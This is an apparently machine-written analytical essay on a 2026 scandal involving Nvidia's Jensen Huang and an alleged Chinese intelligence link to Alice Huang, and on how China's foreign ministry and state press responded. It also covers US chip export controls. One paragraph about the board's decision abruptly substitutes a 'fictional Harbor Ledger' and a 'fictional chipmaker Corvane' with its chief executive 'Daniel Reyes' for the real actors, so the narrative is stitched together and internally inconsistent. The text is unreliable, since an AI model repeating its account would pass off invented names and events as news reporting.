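The subject of Guo's sentence changed between the two briefings. On 30 October he dismissed "the reports in question", which covered, among other things, the woman's alleged role, the American surveillance of her, her closeness to Huang and Trump's decision not to act. He did not single out any of these as false. China could hardly have known what Trump's advisers had told him, so the sentence makes more sense as a rejection of the story overall than as a denial of every claim in it.

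On 9 November he was more precise and rejected the "Chinese spy" allegation itself, which is closer to denying that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. 捕风捉影 means that a claim has poor evidence, though it could still be true, while 污蔑, or slander, implies that the claim is false. Most listeners would take the two phrases together as a denial.

According to Sputnik's Chinese service, a foreign reporter asked whether Guo's answer meant that the ministry denied the reports that the woman had worked for Chinese intelligence. Guo repeated his sentence about the "Chinese spy" allegation word for word instead of saying yes.

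The official English transcript omits this exchange and goes straight from Guo's answer to a Beijing Youth Daily question about relations with Slovakia. Sputnik also recorded a reporter asking whether the affair would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. That may have been part of NBC's question, which the ministry summarised as "similar" without printing it. Guo didn't answer that part, and the transcript doesn't show that anyone asked it.

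The ministry rejected the allegation but would not say plainly that Alice Huang had never worked for Chinese intelligence. Guo also did not rule out that a Chinese agency had taken an interest in Jensen Huang. AP reported in its opening sentence that China had denied "a spy plot attempt to ensnare" him, which was firmer than anything in Guo's answer. Guo mentioned neither a plot nor Jensen Huang.

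Guo's denial is poor evidence either way, because the Chinese government would probably have given the same answer whether or not it had run such an operation. Governments seldom discuss who works for their intelligence services, and the CIA and the National Security Agency had also declined to comment on this story. Spokespeople often repeat an agreed sentence when a reporter presses them, whatever the truth is. The alleged contact was also with the Ministry of State Security, and Guo, who speaks for the foreign ministry, may not have known whom it used as a source.

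### What Chinese and foreign readers learned

At first the state press told Chinese readers plainly what the allegation was. On 30 October China News Service, citing foreign media, reported that anonymous American intelligence officials claimed a woman suspected of intelligence work for China had targeted Huang. It then quoted Guo's denial.

The coverage of 9 November was much less detailed. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that a journalist had asked about "questions related to Nvidia" and that Guo had called the "Chinese spy" allegation baseless and a smear. CCTV did not say who the alleged spy was or what she was accused of doing.

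Xinhua published two different accounts of that day's answer. Its Chinese report said, before giving Guo's reply, that foreign media had been "hyping" (炒作) the presence of a "Chinese spy" in the Nvidia affair. It did not name Huang or mention his admission or the inquiry. Xinhua's English report, published about an hour and a half later, said that Nvidia had opened a probe into Huang, that he had acknowledged an affair, and that US officials said the woman worked for Chinese intelligence. Readers of the English report had already seen the story elsewhere, so a denial without the allegation would have looked odd.

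But people in China could read about the scandal itself. On 11 November National Business Daily, a mainland financial newspaper, reported Huang's admission of infidelity, the board's inquiry and the hiring of Kim. Its website was also running articles on what would happen to Huang's fortune and on a shareholder lawsuit. The most-clicked article was about who would buy Huang's leather jackets now that the fashion house Tom Ford might be losing an unpaid ambassador.

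National Business Daily left out the reason for the inquiry. Nvidia's board had said it was acting on reports of a foreign intelligence effort. The newspaper called it an investigation into "the Jensen Huang incident" and then turned to his apology to his family, so readers could easily have concluded that the former prosecutor Nvidia had hired was investigating adultery.

AP saw the same tendency on 9 November, reporting that Chinese media had largely focused on the affair while state outlets mainly echoed the official line. Some state outlets were already arguing that The New York Times wanted to destabilise relations between the two countries, and AP quoted Global Times on people "firing shots from the shadows" whenever those relations begin to improve. This press commentary went beyond anything Guo had said.

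These reports do not establish censorship, because they contain no evidence that platforms such as Weibo or WeChat removed posts or that officials told editors what to leave out. The Chinese press covered the affair freely but gave the spying claim little coverage. Editors might have done this under instruction, out of caution, or because readers preferred the gossip. Sputnik's Chinese-language site, which belongs to a Russian state agency and has a Beijing registration number, published the whole exchange with Guo, including the follow-up question.

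### The questions about chip policy

Reporters also tried to get Guo to discuss what the scandal meant for American chip controls. At the briefing on 9 November, Bloomberg pointed out that Huang had argued for looser rules and that the Democrats, who might take a different approach to technology curbs, had just won Congress. Yicai carried CCTV's report of an answer on American chip exports that day, but CCTV did not say who had asked the question. The wording matches Guo's reply to AFP about the chips in Hong Kong, so the report is not good evidence of what he told Bloomberg.

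Two days later Reuters asked Guo about American lawmakers who wanted tighter technology restrictions because of their concerns over the Huang affair. Guo said that China's position on American chip exports to China was consistent, according to the news portal iFeng. He did not explain what that position was.

Reuters had given him an easy chance to accuse Washington of using the spy story to justify new curbs, but he did not take it. The ministry was still answering the spying allegation and the chip controls as separate matters on 11 November, and Mao Ning linked them the next day.

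## The resignation and the charge that Washington wanted a pretext, 12 to 16 November

At the foreign ministry's briefing on 12 November, the BBC asked Mao Ning whether China was worried that the spy scandal would affect relations with the United States before the presidents' likely summit the following week. It also asked how China would react if the scandal led Washington to restrict technology exports further. Guo had avoided a similar question from Reuters the day before, but Mao responded with an accusation.

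### Mao's answer to the BBC

Mao referred briefly to the ministry's earlier denials and said that China's progress in science and technology relied on "independent innovation and open cooperation". She then told the United States to stop "fabricating" stories about Chinese spies as a pretext for technology restrictions.

Mao went much further than Guo, who had denied the allegation without saying who was responsible for it. She blamed 美方, "the US side", the ministry's usual term for Washington, and gave a motive. Her verb, 编造, means to make something up, so she was accusing Washington of inventing the allegation, not honestly misreading intelligence.

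AFP's "blockade" was accurate, and the ministry's English version, "restrictions", was softer than what Mao said. Eastmoney, a financial portal that republished CCTV's report, quotes her as saying 科技封锁, "science and technology blockade". 封锁 is the normal Chinese term for a blockade, and the ministry used it in July about American measures against Cuba, according to headlines on National Business Daily's website. The usual word for a restriction is 限制.

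Mao was conciliatory in the second half of her answer. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcript, she said that the two governments were in close communication about contacts between their presidents, and that China was ready to work with the United States to carry out what Trump and Xi had agreed and to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". AFP and Ng quoted only the accusation, which made her answer seem harsher than it was. CCTV reported both halves but reduced the BBC's questions to "questions related to Nvidia", as it had with the questions to Guo on 9 November.

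Mao did not say whether China was worried or how it would react to new curbs, and she did not use the stock phrase about "necessary measures". The ministry had a good reason not to threaten anything, because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen. Mao's complaint was partly routine, since the ministry had told Washington in June to stop politicising and "weaponising" trade and technology, according to another National Business Daily headline. The claim that the spy story served that purpose was new on 12 November.

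### The order of events on 12 November

Mao made her accusation before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, although the two fell on the same date and the accusation could easily be read as a response. Eastmoney posted her words at 15:25 Beijing time (02:25 in New York). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a one-sentence flash about the resignation, is stamped 22:07 Beijing time, and Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026) followed three minutes later. Unless Xinhua was very slow to report the news, Nvidia made its announcement more than six hours after Mao's answer.

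The board had probably accepted Huang's resignation by the time Mao spoke. It did so on 11 November, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), and it was 23:25 that day at Nvidia's headquarters in California when Eastmoney posted Mao's words. Nothing suggests that the ministry knew of the decision. It could see that Huang was in trouble, since Nvidia's shares had fallen 9 per cent in after-hours trading, but the BBC's questions and Mao's answer concerned only the scandal.

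Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Kress would run the company while remaining finance chief, and the board would consider internal and external candidates to succeed Huang permanently. Nvidia also appointed its first chair, Harvey C. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys. Jones said he expected operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption.

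Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Its press release thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and did not mention the affair, the board's inquiry, Alice Huang or China. The release therefore offered no support to anyone in Beijing who wanted to argue that American politics had forced him out, or to anyone in Washington who wanted to treat his departure as proof of espionage.

### The briefings of 13 and 16 November

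The ministry's first chance to comment on the resignation came on Friday 13 November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026) shows that Bloomberg asked about the affair twice, but no one asked what China thought of Huang's departure, and Mao did not raise it.

Bloomberg first asked about a CNN report that cast doubt on the spying claim. Later it asked about its own report of banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who was reportedly in Beijing. Mao said she was "not familiar with the situation". In the same turn, Bloomberg asked whether American moves to block Chinese companies from using computing power overseas would violate the two countries' trade truce, and how China would respond.

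Bloomberg's question gave Mao an even better opening for the pretext charge than the BBC's had, because it named the curbs that Washington was preparing, but she did not repeat the charge. She said that China opposed the "abuse of export control measures", which disrupted global supply chains and served nobody's interests, and that the two countries should keep their economic ties developing steadily. She did not say whether the moves would violate the truce or how China would respond. The ministry had made the accusation in a single sentence of one answer on 12 November, and a day later it returned to its standard complaint about export controls.

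Chinese readers again saw only part of the question. China.com, a mainland news portal, reported that Bloomberg had asked about Nvidia chips "appearing" in a Shanghai data centre. Its report left out that the chips were banned, that the data centre was linked to Alice Huang, and that she was said to be in Beijing.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry held no briefings over the weekend. Questions about the coming summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents took up much of its briefing on Monday 16 November. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026) contains nothing about Huang, Nvidia or spying. The most closely related question came from Bloomberg, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other parties. Mao replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should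 not form "exclusive groupings" around it.

In the official transcripts, the foreign ministry commented on the spying claim but not on the resignation. Ministry staff can leave exchanges out of transcripts, as they did with Guo's follow-up answer on 9 November, so this doesn't prove that nobody asked about the resignation. But headlines from this period that say "China" reacted to it cannot be describing an official statement.

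### CNN's report and Mao's refusal to use it

CNN reported that American intelligence agencies were still trying to understand Alice Huang's relationship with the Chinese government. Several sources told the network that the intelligence collected on her did not prove she was spying for Beijing, and that calling her a spy was "over-torqued", meaning roughly that it overstated the evidence. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters it had not been determined whether she was a spy.

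In *The Alice Huang spy narrative is collapsing, agencies say no evidence*, the forum user lasereye (2026) reposted a summary of the doubts by David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI. Sacks asked whether there was clear and convincing evidence that Alice Huang was a spy, and listed the attorney general, the CIA and the director of national intelligence as saying "no". He presented the people he quoted as having cleared her, but their statements show that they were undecided. The attorney general had "no conclusions reached", the CIA was "not yet convinced", and the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee said after a briefing that he didn't know.

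Other officials told CNN anonymously that it "strains credulity" to think she was not acting for the Chinese government. As Sacks quotes them, their reason was simply that she was a successful Chinese businesswoman working with one of America's most powerful companies. That is a very poor argument, since it would make suspects of a great many people. But Sacks had every incentive to pick the weakest line in the story.

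When Bloomberg asked about CNN's report, Mao said only that the ministry had made its position clear on the "so-called 'Chinese spy' allegation". The report was the most helpful American news story of the fortnight for her, but it also contradicted her claim that Washington had made up the allegation. CNN described agencies that had gathered real intelligence and disagreed about what it meant. If she had welcomed the report, she would have had to explain why people fabricating a case against China were telling journalists that they couldn't prove it.

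After Jensen Huang's return, senior officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that officials had told congressional staff that China's Ministry of State Security may have been watching her and seeking information from her after the affair began. On that account, she could have been a target of Chinese intelligence rather than its agent, and her reported contacts with one of its officers would fit either reading.

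The closest thing to support for the word "fabricating" comes from an American journalist. Klippenstein (2026), in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax*, wrote that US intelligence never concluded that Alice Huang was a spy. He blamed the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, a critic of China and a longtime opponent of Jensen Huang's, for exaggerating preliminary findings to the press. If he is right, a senior official with a motive did mislead the public, which is much of what Mao alleged. But Klippenstein relied on unnamed sources, just as The New York Times did. He also says that the agencies came across Alice Huang during routine surveillance, so even in his account the story had some basis.

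### Who in Washington wanted tighter controls

Mao's charge could be partly right even if the story was true, because several American politicians plainly used the affair to get restrictions they already wanted.

On 9 November the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said that Congress needed more information about Nvidia. He also backed limits on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* (2026). The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 12 November that a consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports. Lawmakers were then pressing for at least four chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.

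Mao made her accusation before dawn on Thursday, Washington time. Johnson's remarks, the best evidence for it, came later that day.

Other demands were about finding out what had happened. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) announced letters asking Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, to appear before Congress. Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026) reported that lawmakers also wanted oversight of how the department had handled export policy. Congress would be expected to ask such questions after reports of a possible intelligence operation against the head of the country's most important chip company, whatever its views on exports.

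The charge fits the Trump administration much less well. Trump and members of his cabinet had reportedly known about the affair for months. *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had received a classified memo based on the surveillance of Alice Huang and an inquiry into Megaspeed. Yet his department had spent the past year relaxing chip controls, according to *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* (Tatlow, 2026). An administration looking for an excuse to tighten them would hardly have kept this one secret. The story came out through leaks, which may well have come from opponents of Trump's policy.

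Mao's term "US side" groups all of these people together as one actor. "Pretext" is a hostile but recognisable description of how the hawks in Congress used the scandal, though it gets the facts about the White House almost backwards.

### How old the plans for remote access were

The rule the Commerce Department filed on 16 November dealt with remote access, which had worried American officials for years. In October 2023, when the department updated its chip controls, it asked for public comments on what to do about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

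Soon afterwards, in April 2024, Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act. His bill would let the department control the use of chips over a network as well as their export. The House passed it that September, but it died in the Senate. The House passed a new version by a large majority in January 2026, nine months before the first report about Alice Huang. The Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, also came before the scandal.

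So the affair did not give Washington the idea, but the earlier proposals don't show when the department started drafting the rule. By 13 November Bloomberg was already asking Mao about the department's plans, so the work was under way before the filing. The filing came eighteen days after the first New York Times report, which is very little time to write a complicated regulation from nothing, so officials probably had much of it ready.

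The scandal also gave the department a reason to act whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. Megaspeed, which had spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips according to The New York Times, was a large and well-publicised example of the gap that Lawler's bill would close. The allegation of smuggled chips in Shanghai, if true, would also be a reason for stricter enforcement.

The timing is the best evidence that the affair hastened the rule. After a year of loosening controls, the department tightened them four days after Huang resigned and two days before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen. An administration that wanted a smooth meeting with Xi would normally have waited. But lawmakers were threatening to write their own restrictions and to question Kessler about his record, and Huang, the most vocal opponent of new curbs, had just lost his job. Shares in Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company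 Z.ai had already fallen on 13 November because investors feared tighter controls, Ng reported.

On present evidence, the scandal did not cause the new curbs but probably brought them forward. The inference about timing is based on dates and incentives, and a document showing that the department had fixed its filing date before 29 October would overturn it.

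## How state media explained the resignation

Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure, and the foreign ministry did not comment on it, so China's state press could supply its own explanation. Its writers made four claims: that politics had overridden a company's own decision, that American politicians invoke "national security" without a verifiable threat, that Washington singles out prominent people of Chinese descent, and that tighter chip curbs will fail because they push China to innovate. All the articles discussed here appeared in English, so they were written at least partly for foreigners.

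### The articles and their sources

Global Times published an unsigned commentary at 11:33 Beijing time on 13 November, about thirteen hours after Xinhua's news flash about the resignation. The commentary quoted no experts. Its main evidence was a post on X by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who wanted answers about how people at Nvidia "may have put U.S. national security at risk". The newspaper said American politicians repeatedly take an individual case, stir up public debate and then present it as a risk to the whole country. It warned that other technology entrepreneurs would be next.

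Zhang's article appeared two hours later and cited the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua and Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Ma thought that "a corporate governance matter" had become a geopolitical case. Chen said the initiative in Nvidia's business decisions might be shifting to the US government. The article attributed its most provocative claim, that Huang's ancestry made him an easy target for "radical anti-China politicians", only to unnamed "Chinese analysts".

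The newspaper's third article that day was almost free of politics. Chen and Yin (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period*, asked what Nvidia would lose. Liu Dian of Fudan University thought Huang's very centralised leadership would be hard to reproduce, and advised watching how Nvidia carried out its strategy over one to three years. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen, said that CUDA, the software platform that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, would outlast Huang's leadership. He expected many chipmakers to compete in a "Warring States period", a reference to the era of rival kingdoms in ancient China. An Bo, a professor in Singapore, worried about smaller AI companies that depend on outside financing.

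On 15 November, Chen Qingrui (2026) returned to political explanations in *Nvidia succession turmoil*. Chen quoted Xiang Ligang, who runs a technology industry alliance in Beijing, and Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, a research institute under the commerce ministry. Zhou argued that companies become less willing to take technical risks when they have to keep guessing how regulation will change next.

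Yicai Global's *Impact of Jensen Huang Incident on US Tech Talent Policy*, an opinion piece by Hou Guanhua dated 20 November, is mostly about race and American party politics. Hou quotes no outside experts on either subject. Yicai belongs to the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, but it is a business outlet and much less of a political mouthpiece than Global Times.

Beijing Review, a state-run weekly magazine for foreign readers, was the last to publish. It posted Eric Hovagim's *Another Chip in the Wall* (2026), "a look into Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia", on the day the board brought Huang back. Hovagim wrote about American industrial policy rather than the scandal, and relied on published figures instead of interviews.

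### Whether politics overrode Nvidia's board

Ma Jihua made this claim most strongly. He said the resignation looked like an internal Nvidia decision about Huang's personal issues, but that political pressure and a media scandal had in substance overridden the company. Zhang was more careful, writing that pressure from politicians and the press "may have played a decisive role" and acknowledging that Nvidia had not explained the resignation.

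Most of what is known about the board's reasons comes from anonymous insiders, whose accounts suggest that Huang's own conduct mattered most. *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by Business Standard, reports that the Times first asked Nvidia about Alice Huang in September 2025. According to the investigation, the company insisted that the relationship was just business, and Huang maintained this for thirteen months.

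Nvidia's directors did not rush to remove Huang. Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026) described the board as dominated by his long-time investors, business partners and friends, and reluctant even to comment when the spying report appeared. On 6 November the Financial Times cited US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted Huang at his house, and Huang confessed. Most directors still didn't want to take a public position until Teter told them they had to act.

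On 11 November, a reporter from the fictional Harbor Ledger called Daniel Reyes, chief executive of the fictional chipmaker Corvane, about a second affair, with an executive who reported to him. The directors met remotely that day and talked late into the night. They left him no choice but to resign, according to the Ledger.

This sequence of events counts against Ma Jihua's theory. Huang kept his job for almost two weeks after the spying allegation became public, but the board acted within a day of learning about the second affair, which had no reported connection with China. American companies sometimes dismiss chief executives over relationships with employees without any geopolitical motive, as McDonald's did in 2019.

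Huang's reported dishonesty seems to have weighed on the directors as well. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) relayed a Wired report whose sources said that his repeated lying, more than the affairs themselves, was the board's main reason for removing him. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its announcement of his return offers some support. Nvidia said that after several discussions with Huang the board was "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor", which the board would have had little reason to mention if nobody had doubted it.

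The directors' formal inquiry concerns the reported foreign intelligence effort and was still going on when they reinstated him, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Huang gave a different account. He told a Senate committee under oath on 3 December that he had resigned voluntarily, and he cited his relationship with an employee. "The board did not ask me to leave," he said. Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that at least one director had pressed him to quit before the meeting. One of Semafor's sources said that Huang was told to prepare his resignation or possibly be fired. These accounts disagree about whether he left voluntarily, but in none of them did a politician force him out.

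Politics helped bring the affair into the open. Without leaks from officials who had seen the surveillance, the board might never have learned that Huang had lied, and Congress was already demanding answers when the directors met. But Trump, the most powerful politician involved, wanted Huang to keep his job. Two people briefed on a call between them told The New York Times that Trump urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026). The Global Times articles of 13 November appeared before that report, but none of them mentions Trump's public support for Huang, which had begun two weeks earlier.

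The argument fits Huang's return much better than his departure. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chair said on 17 November that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Six days later the board reinstated him after hearing from senior US officials, and Trump took the credit. But *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) also pointed to pressure from a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares and from lobbying by technology executives such as Elon Musk.

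Chen Qingrui also blamed politics for Nvidia's difficulty in finding a successor, but the experts in the article pointed to the way the company itself was run. Zhou said Nvidia had largely revolved around Huang, which made it vulnerable if he left suddenly, and Xiang noted that it had no clear successor ready. About 60 executives reported directly to Huang, according to Bloomberg.

Hovagim had a stronger case because it did not depend on the resignation. He argued that Washington preaches free markets while managing the chip industry itself. He correctly noted that it had demanded 15 per cent of revenue in exchange for Chinese export licences and had taken an $8.9 billion stake in Intel in August 2025. He added that Nvidia had quietly given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom. These examples show that the government is deeply involved in the chip business, but not that it chose Nvidia's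 chief executive.

But Hovagim also opened by insinuating that the Trump administration had threatened Huang. Trump had told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that his administration had warned the head of a big AI company, whom he didn't name, to get ready for jail. Hovagim thought it "worth noting" that Huang is one of the few such executives with a wife and children. That is not evidence that Trump meant Huang, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with everything Trump was saying about him in public.

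A complaint about political interference in companies is also odd coming from China's state press. In *Jensen Huang*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Isabel Hilton wrote that Beijing would recognise Trump's kind of intervention, except that in China it tends to end in removal. Her example was Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, who largely disappeared from public view after 2020.

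### "National security" without a verifiable threat

The unsigned commentary focused on the word "may" in Schumer's post. The newspaper wrote that politicians can use the word to cast suspicion without establishing that anyone did wrong. It then listed three things about Huang that they could portray as dangerous: he lobbied for chip exports to China, he reportedly had a relationship with a woman suspected of intelligence ties, and he had influence in Washington while doing business with China.

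This criticism is fair as it applies to the spying allegation. Ng also noted that US officials had not given evidence for their claims, and American agencies disagreed about what their intelligence meant. The first and third items on the list also describe what any large exporter does. Lobbying for market access is not a security threat, and some of Huang's critics treated his views on exports as suspicious in themselves.

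A chief executive who hides an affair is open to blackmail whether or not his partner is a spy, because anyone who learns of it can threaten to reveal it. The woman in this case had also led Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, and The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that the company was under investigation for smuggling chips into China. The Global Times articles of 13 and 15 November do not mention Megaspeed, and this omission makes "national security" look like a slogan that politicians attached to a love affair.

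Huang's later testimony strengthened the case for asking questions. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Huang had not disclosed the affair to his board. According to Raw Story, he also said he had left it off security clearance paperwork because lawyers told him he didn't need to report it. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quoted him as saying he now believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. This was not an admission that Megaspeed had smuggled any, and he maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. But smuggling is a concrete threat to the export controls, and investigators can verify it with shipping records and serial numbers.

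The newspaper could not have known on 13 November what Huang would say in December. But it could have recognised that Schumer was asking for an inquiry, and that "may" is the right word before an inquiry has found anything. It might also have applied the same test to China's internet regulator, which summoned Nvidia in 2025 over "backdoors" in the H20 without publishing any technical evidence of them.

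### Chinese descent and the China Initiative

The commentary argued that the more successful people of Chinese descent become, and the more they work between the two countries, the easier it is for Washington to single them out. Hou made this argument at greater length. He described Huang as a business leader, a Chinese-American, a man involved with a Chinese woman, and a lobbyist for chip exports, and argued that these identities together gave the affair "a politicized, and even racialized, tone". He also wrote that some Chinese-American women scientists had felt forced to post "I am not a Chinese spy" on social media, though he named none of them.

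Hou's main precedent was the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018, during Trump's first term, to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors increasingly used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or positions, and several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.

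MIT Technology Review built a database of the cases and reported in December 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no evidence that prejudice motivated the prosecutions, but accepted that grouping them under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

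Hou exaggerated when he wrote that most of the cases were later shown to be baseless. Many were still pending when the journalists counted, and some of the others were serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal American aviation technology. The next month another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his ties to a Chinese university. But Hou was right that the programme frightened Chinese-American scientists, including many who were never accused of anything, and they had good reason to be nervous when another spy story broke.

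It's less clear that Huang belongs in the same category. Hu and Chen faced criminal charges that failed, while Huang faced no charges and admitted the conduct that led to his resignation. The senators who questioned him in December focused on that conduct and on the access he had given a suspected agent. According to Mollman and Feldman, Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance more than naivety. Her colleague Pete Ricketts questioned his credibility, and senators from both parties pressed him about smuggling and export rules.

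Congress would be very unlikely to ignore a chief executive of any ancestry who had a secret affair with a Chinese customer under investigation for smuggling. Huang also had defenders at the top of American politics and business, which the defendants of the China Initiative mostly lacked. Nolan reported that Trump called him a "great patriot and national treasure". Huang's critics may still have been prejudiced, but this support makes it hard to argue that his ancestry was the deciding factor in his resignation.

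The argument is stronger when applied to Alice Huang, because some of the officials who told CNN that she must be working for Beijing seem to have based this largely on her nationality. Hou objected that the allegation encouraged Americans to imagine Chinese women as "honey pots", a spying term for people who seduce their targets. But he and Global Times wrote far more about Jensen Huang.

Global Times, a party newspaper, inconsistently criticized American politicians for seeing Huang as Chinese before anything else while doing so itself. It used his case to argue that America depends on "top Chinese talent" and then treats it as a threat. Huang was born in Taiwan, moved to the United States at nine and is an American citizen.

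Hou was more convincing on American politics, where he recognized that people in Washington had different aims. He described Democrats attacking Huang to hurt Trump, Republican hawks using Huang against China, and Trump defending Huang. This fits the evidence better than Mao Ning's charge, made the day before the first Global Times pieces, that "the US side" had invented the spy story as a pretext.

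Hou then conceded that reports of involvement by Anthropic, an American AI company, were unconfirmed, but argued that it clearly had a motive because it stood to benefit. Huawei also stood to benefit if Washington responded by cutting off Nvidia's sales to China, but no one would take that as evidence that Huawei leaked the story.

### Whether curbs push China to innovate

Zhang's article made the standard claim that American restrictions have never stopped Chinese technology and may speed it up. Ma Jihua expected new curbs to have a limited direct effect on China's AI chip market, because Nvidia had little room left to grow there. Hovagim went further and wrote that export controls had "incubated" the industry they were meant to contain. Chinese chipmakers now had a protected home market and a strong reason to catch up.

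The argument also has supporters outside China. Hovagim pointed out that Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that the bans had "largely backfired". Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, similarly argued in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington was pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so building the rival it feared.

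Hovagim's best figure is a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers will hold roughly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That is a major change for a market Nvidia once dominated, but market share is weak evidence of how good the chips are or whether there are enough of them. Washington barred Nvidia's best products and Beijing kept out most of the rest, so domestic firms were bound to win most of the remaining sales.

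The evidence on performance is much less favorable to Huawei. In September 2025, the company announced that its Ascend 950 chips, planned for 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That equals about 8,000 on the scale used in US export rules, total processing performance (TPP). The H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, scores roughly twice as high. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking very large numbers of chips, which uses more electricity.

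Output is the bigger problem. Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026. Reuters found about that many H200s piling up in Hong Kong, so Beijing was apparently holding back as many foreign chips as Huawei planned to make of its leading model in a year.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year and about 4 per cent in 2026. McGuire is a former US official who supports the controls, and his figures for 2026 were forecasts, but his estimates would have to be far too low for Huawei to be close to Nvidia. By his estimates, Chinese output can grow quickly while the gap widens, because Nvidia is growing faster.

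Chinese buyers also bid up the price of H200 servers steeply, which suggests that domestic chips were scarce or inferior. According to Hilton, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that smuggled American chips may supply as much as a third of China's AI computing power. If so, some of the progress that Global Times credits to homegrown innovation depended on smuggled Nvidia hardware.

Hovagim was more candid about these weaknesses than the newspaper. He conceded that China still faces bottlenecks in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on a chip, and in high-bandwidth memory. American-led controls cover both. The controls give Chinese chipmakers more customers, which can raise investment, but also deny them some of the equipment and components they need, which can hold down production.

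He also cited past successes. Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor in 2023, and in January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones. Both are good evidence that the controls did not stop Chinese engineers. His other examples of electric cars, solar panels and batteries are weaker, because Chinese firms came to lead those industries through subsidies, scale and fierce competition at home, without a foreign blockade forcing them to.

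It's also unclear how much of China's chip effort the controls caused. Beijing set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the rules of October 2022. The third fund, worth $47 billion according to Mueller, followed in May 2024. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips, but China would have made the effort anyway.

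The two Chinese scholars Ng interviewed were more measured than the state press. Even Wu Xinbo, the foreign ministry adviser who expected tighter curbs to help Chinese chipmakers, accepted that American chips still performed better. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that even with more determination, China could not match Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix in the short term, and that the pressure on China would "certainly increase".

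On the 2026 evidence, the curbs helped Chinese chipmakers win customers at home but left China short of computing power. Whether they look like a failure in ten years depends mostly on lithography and memory.

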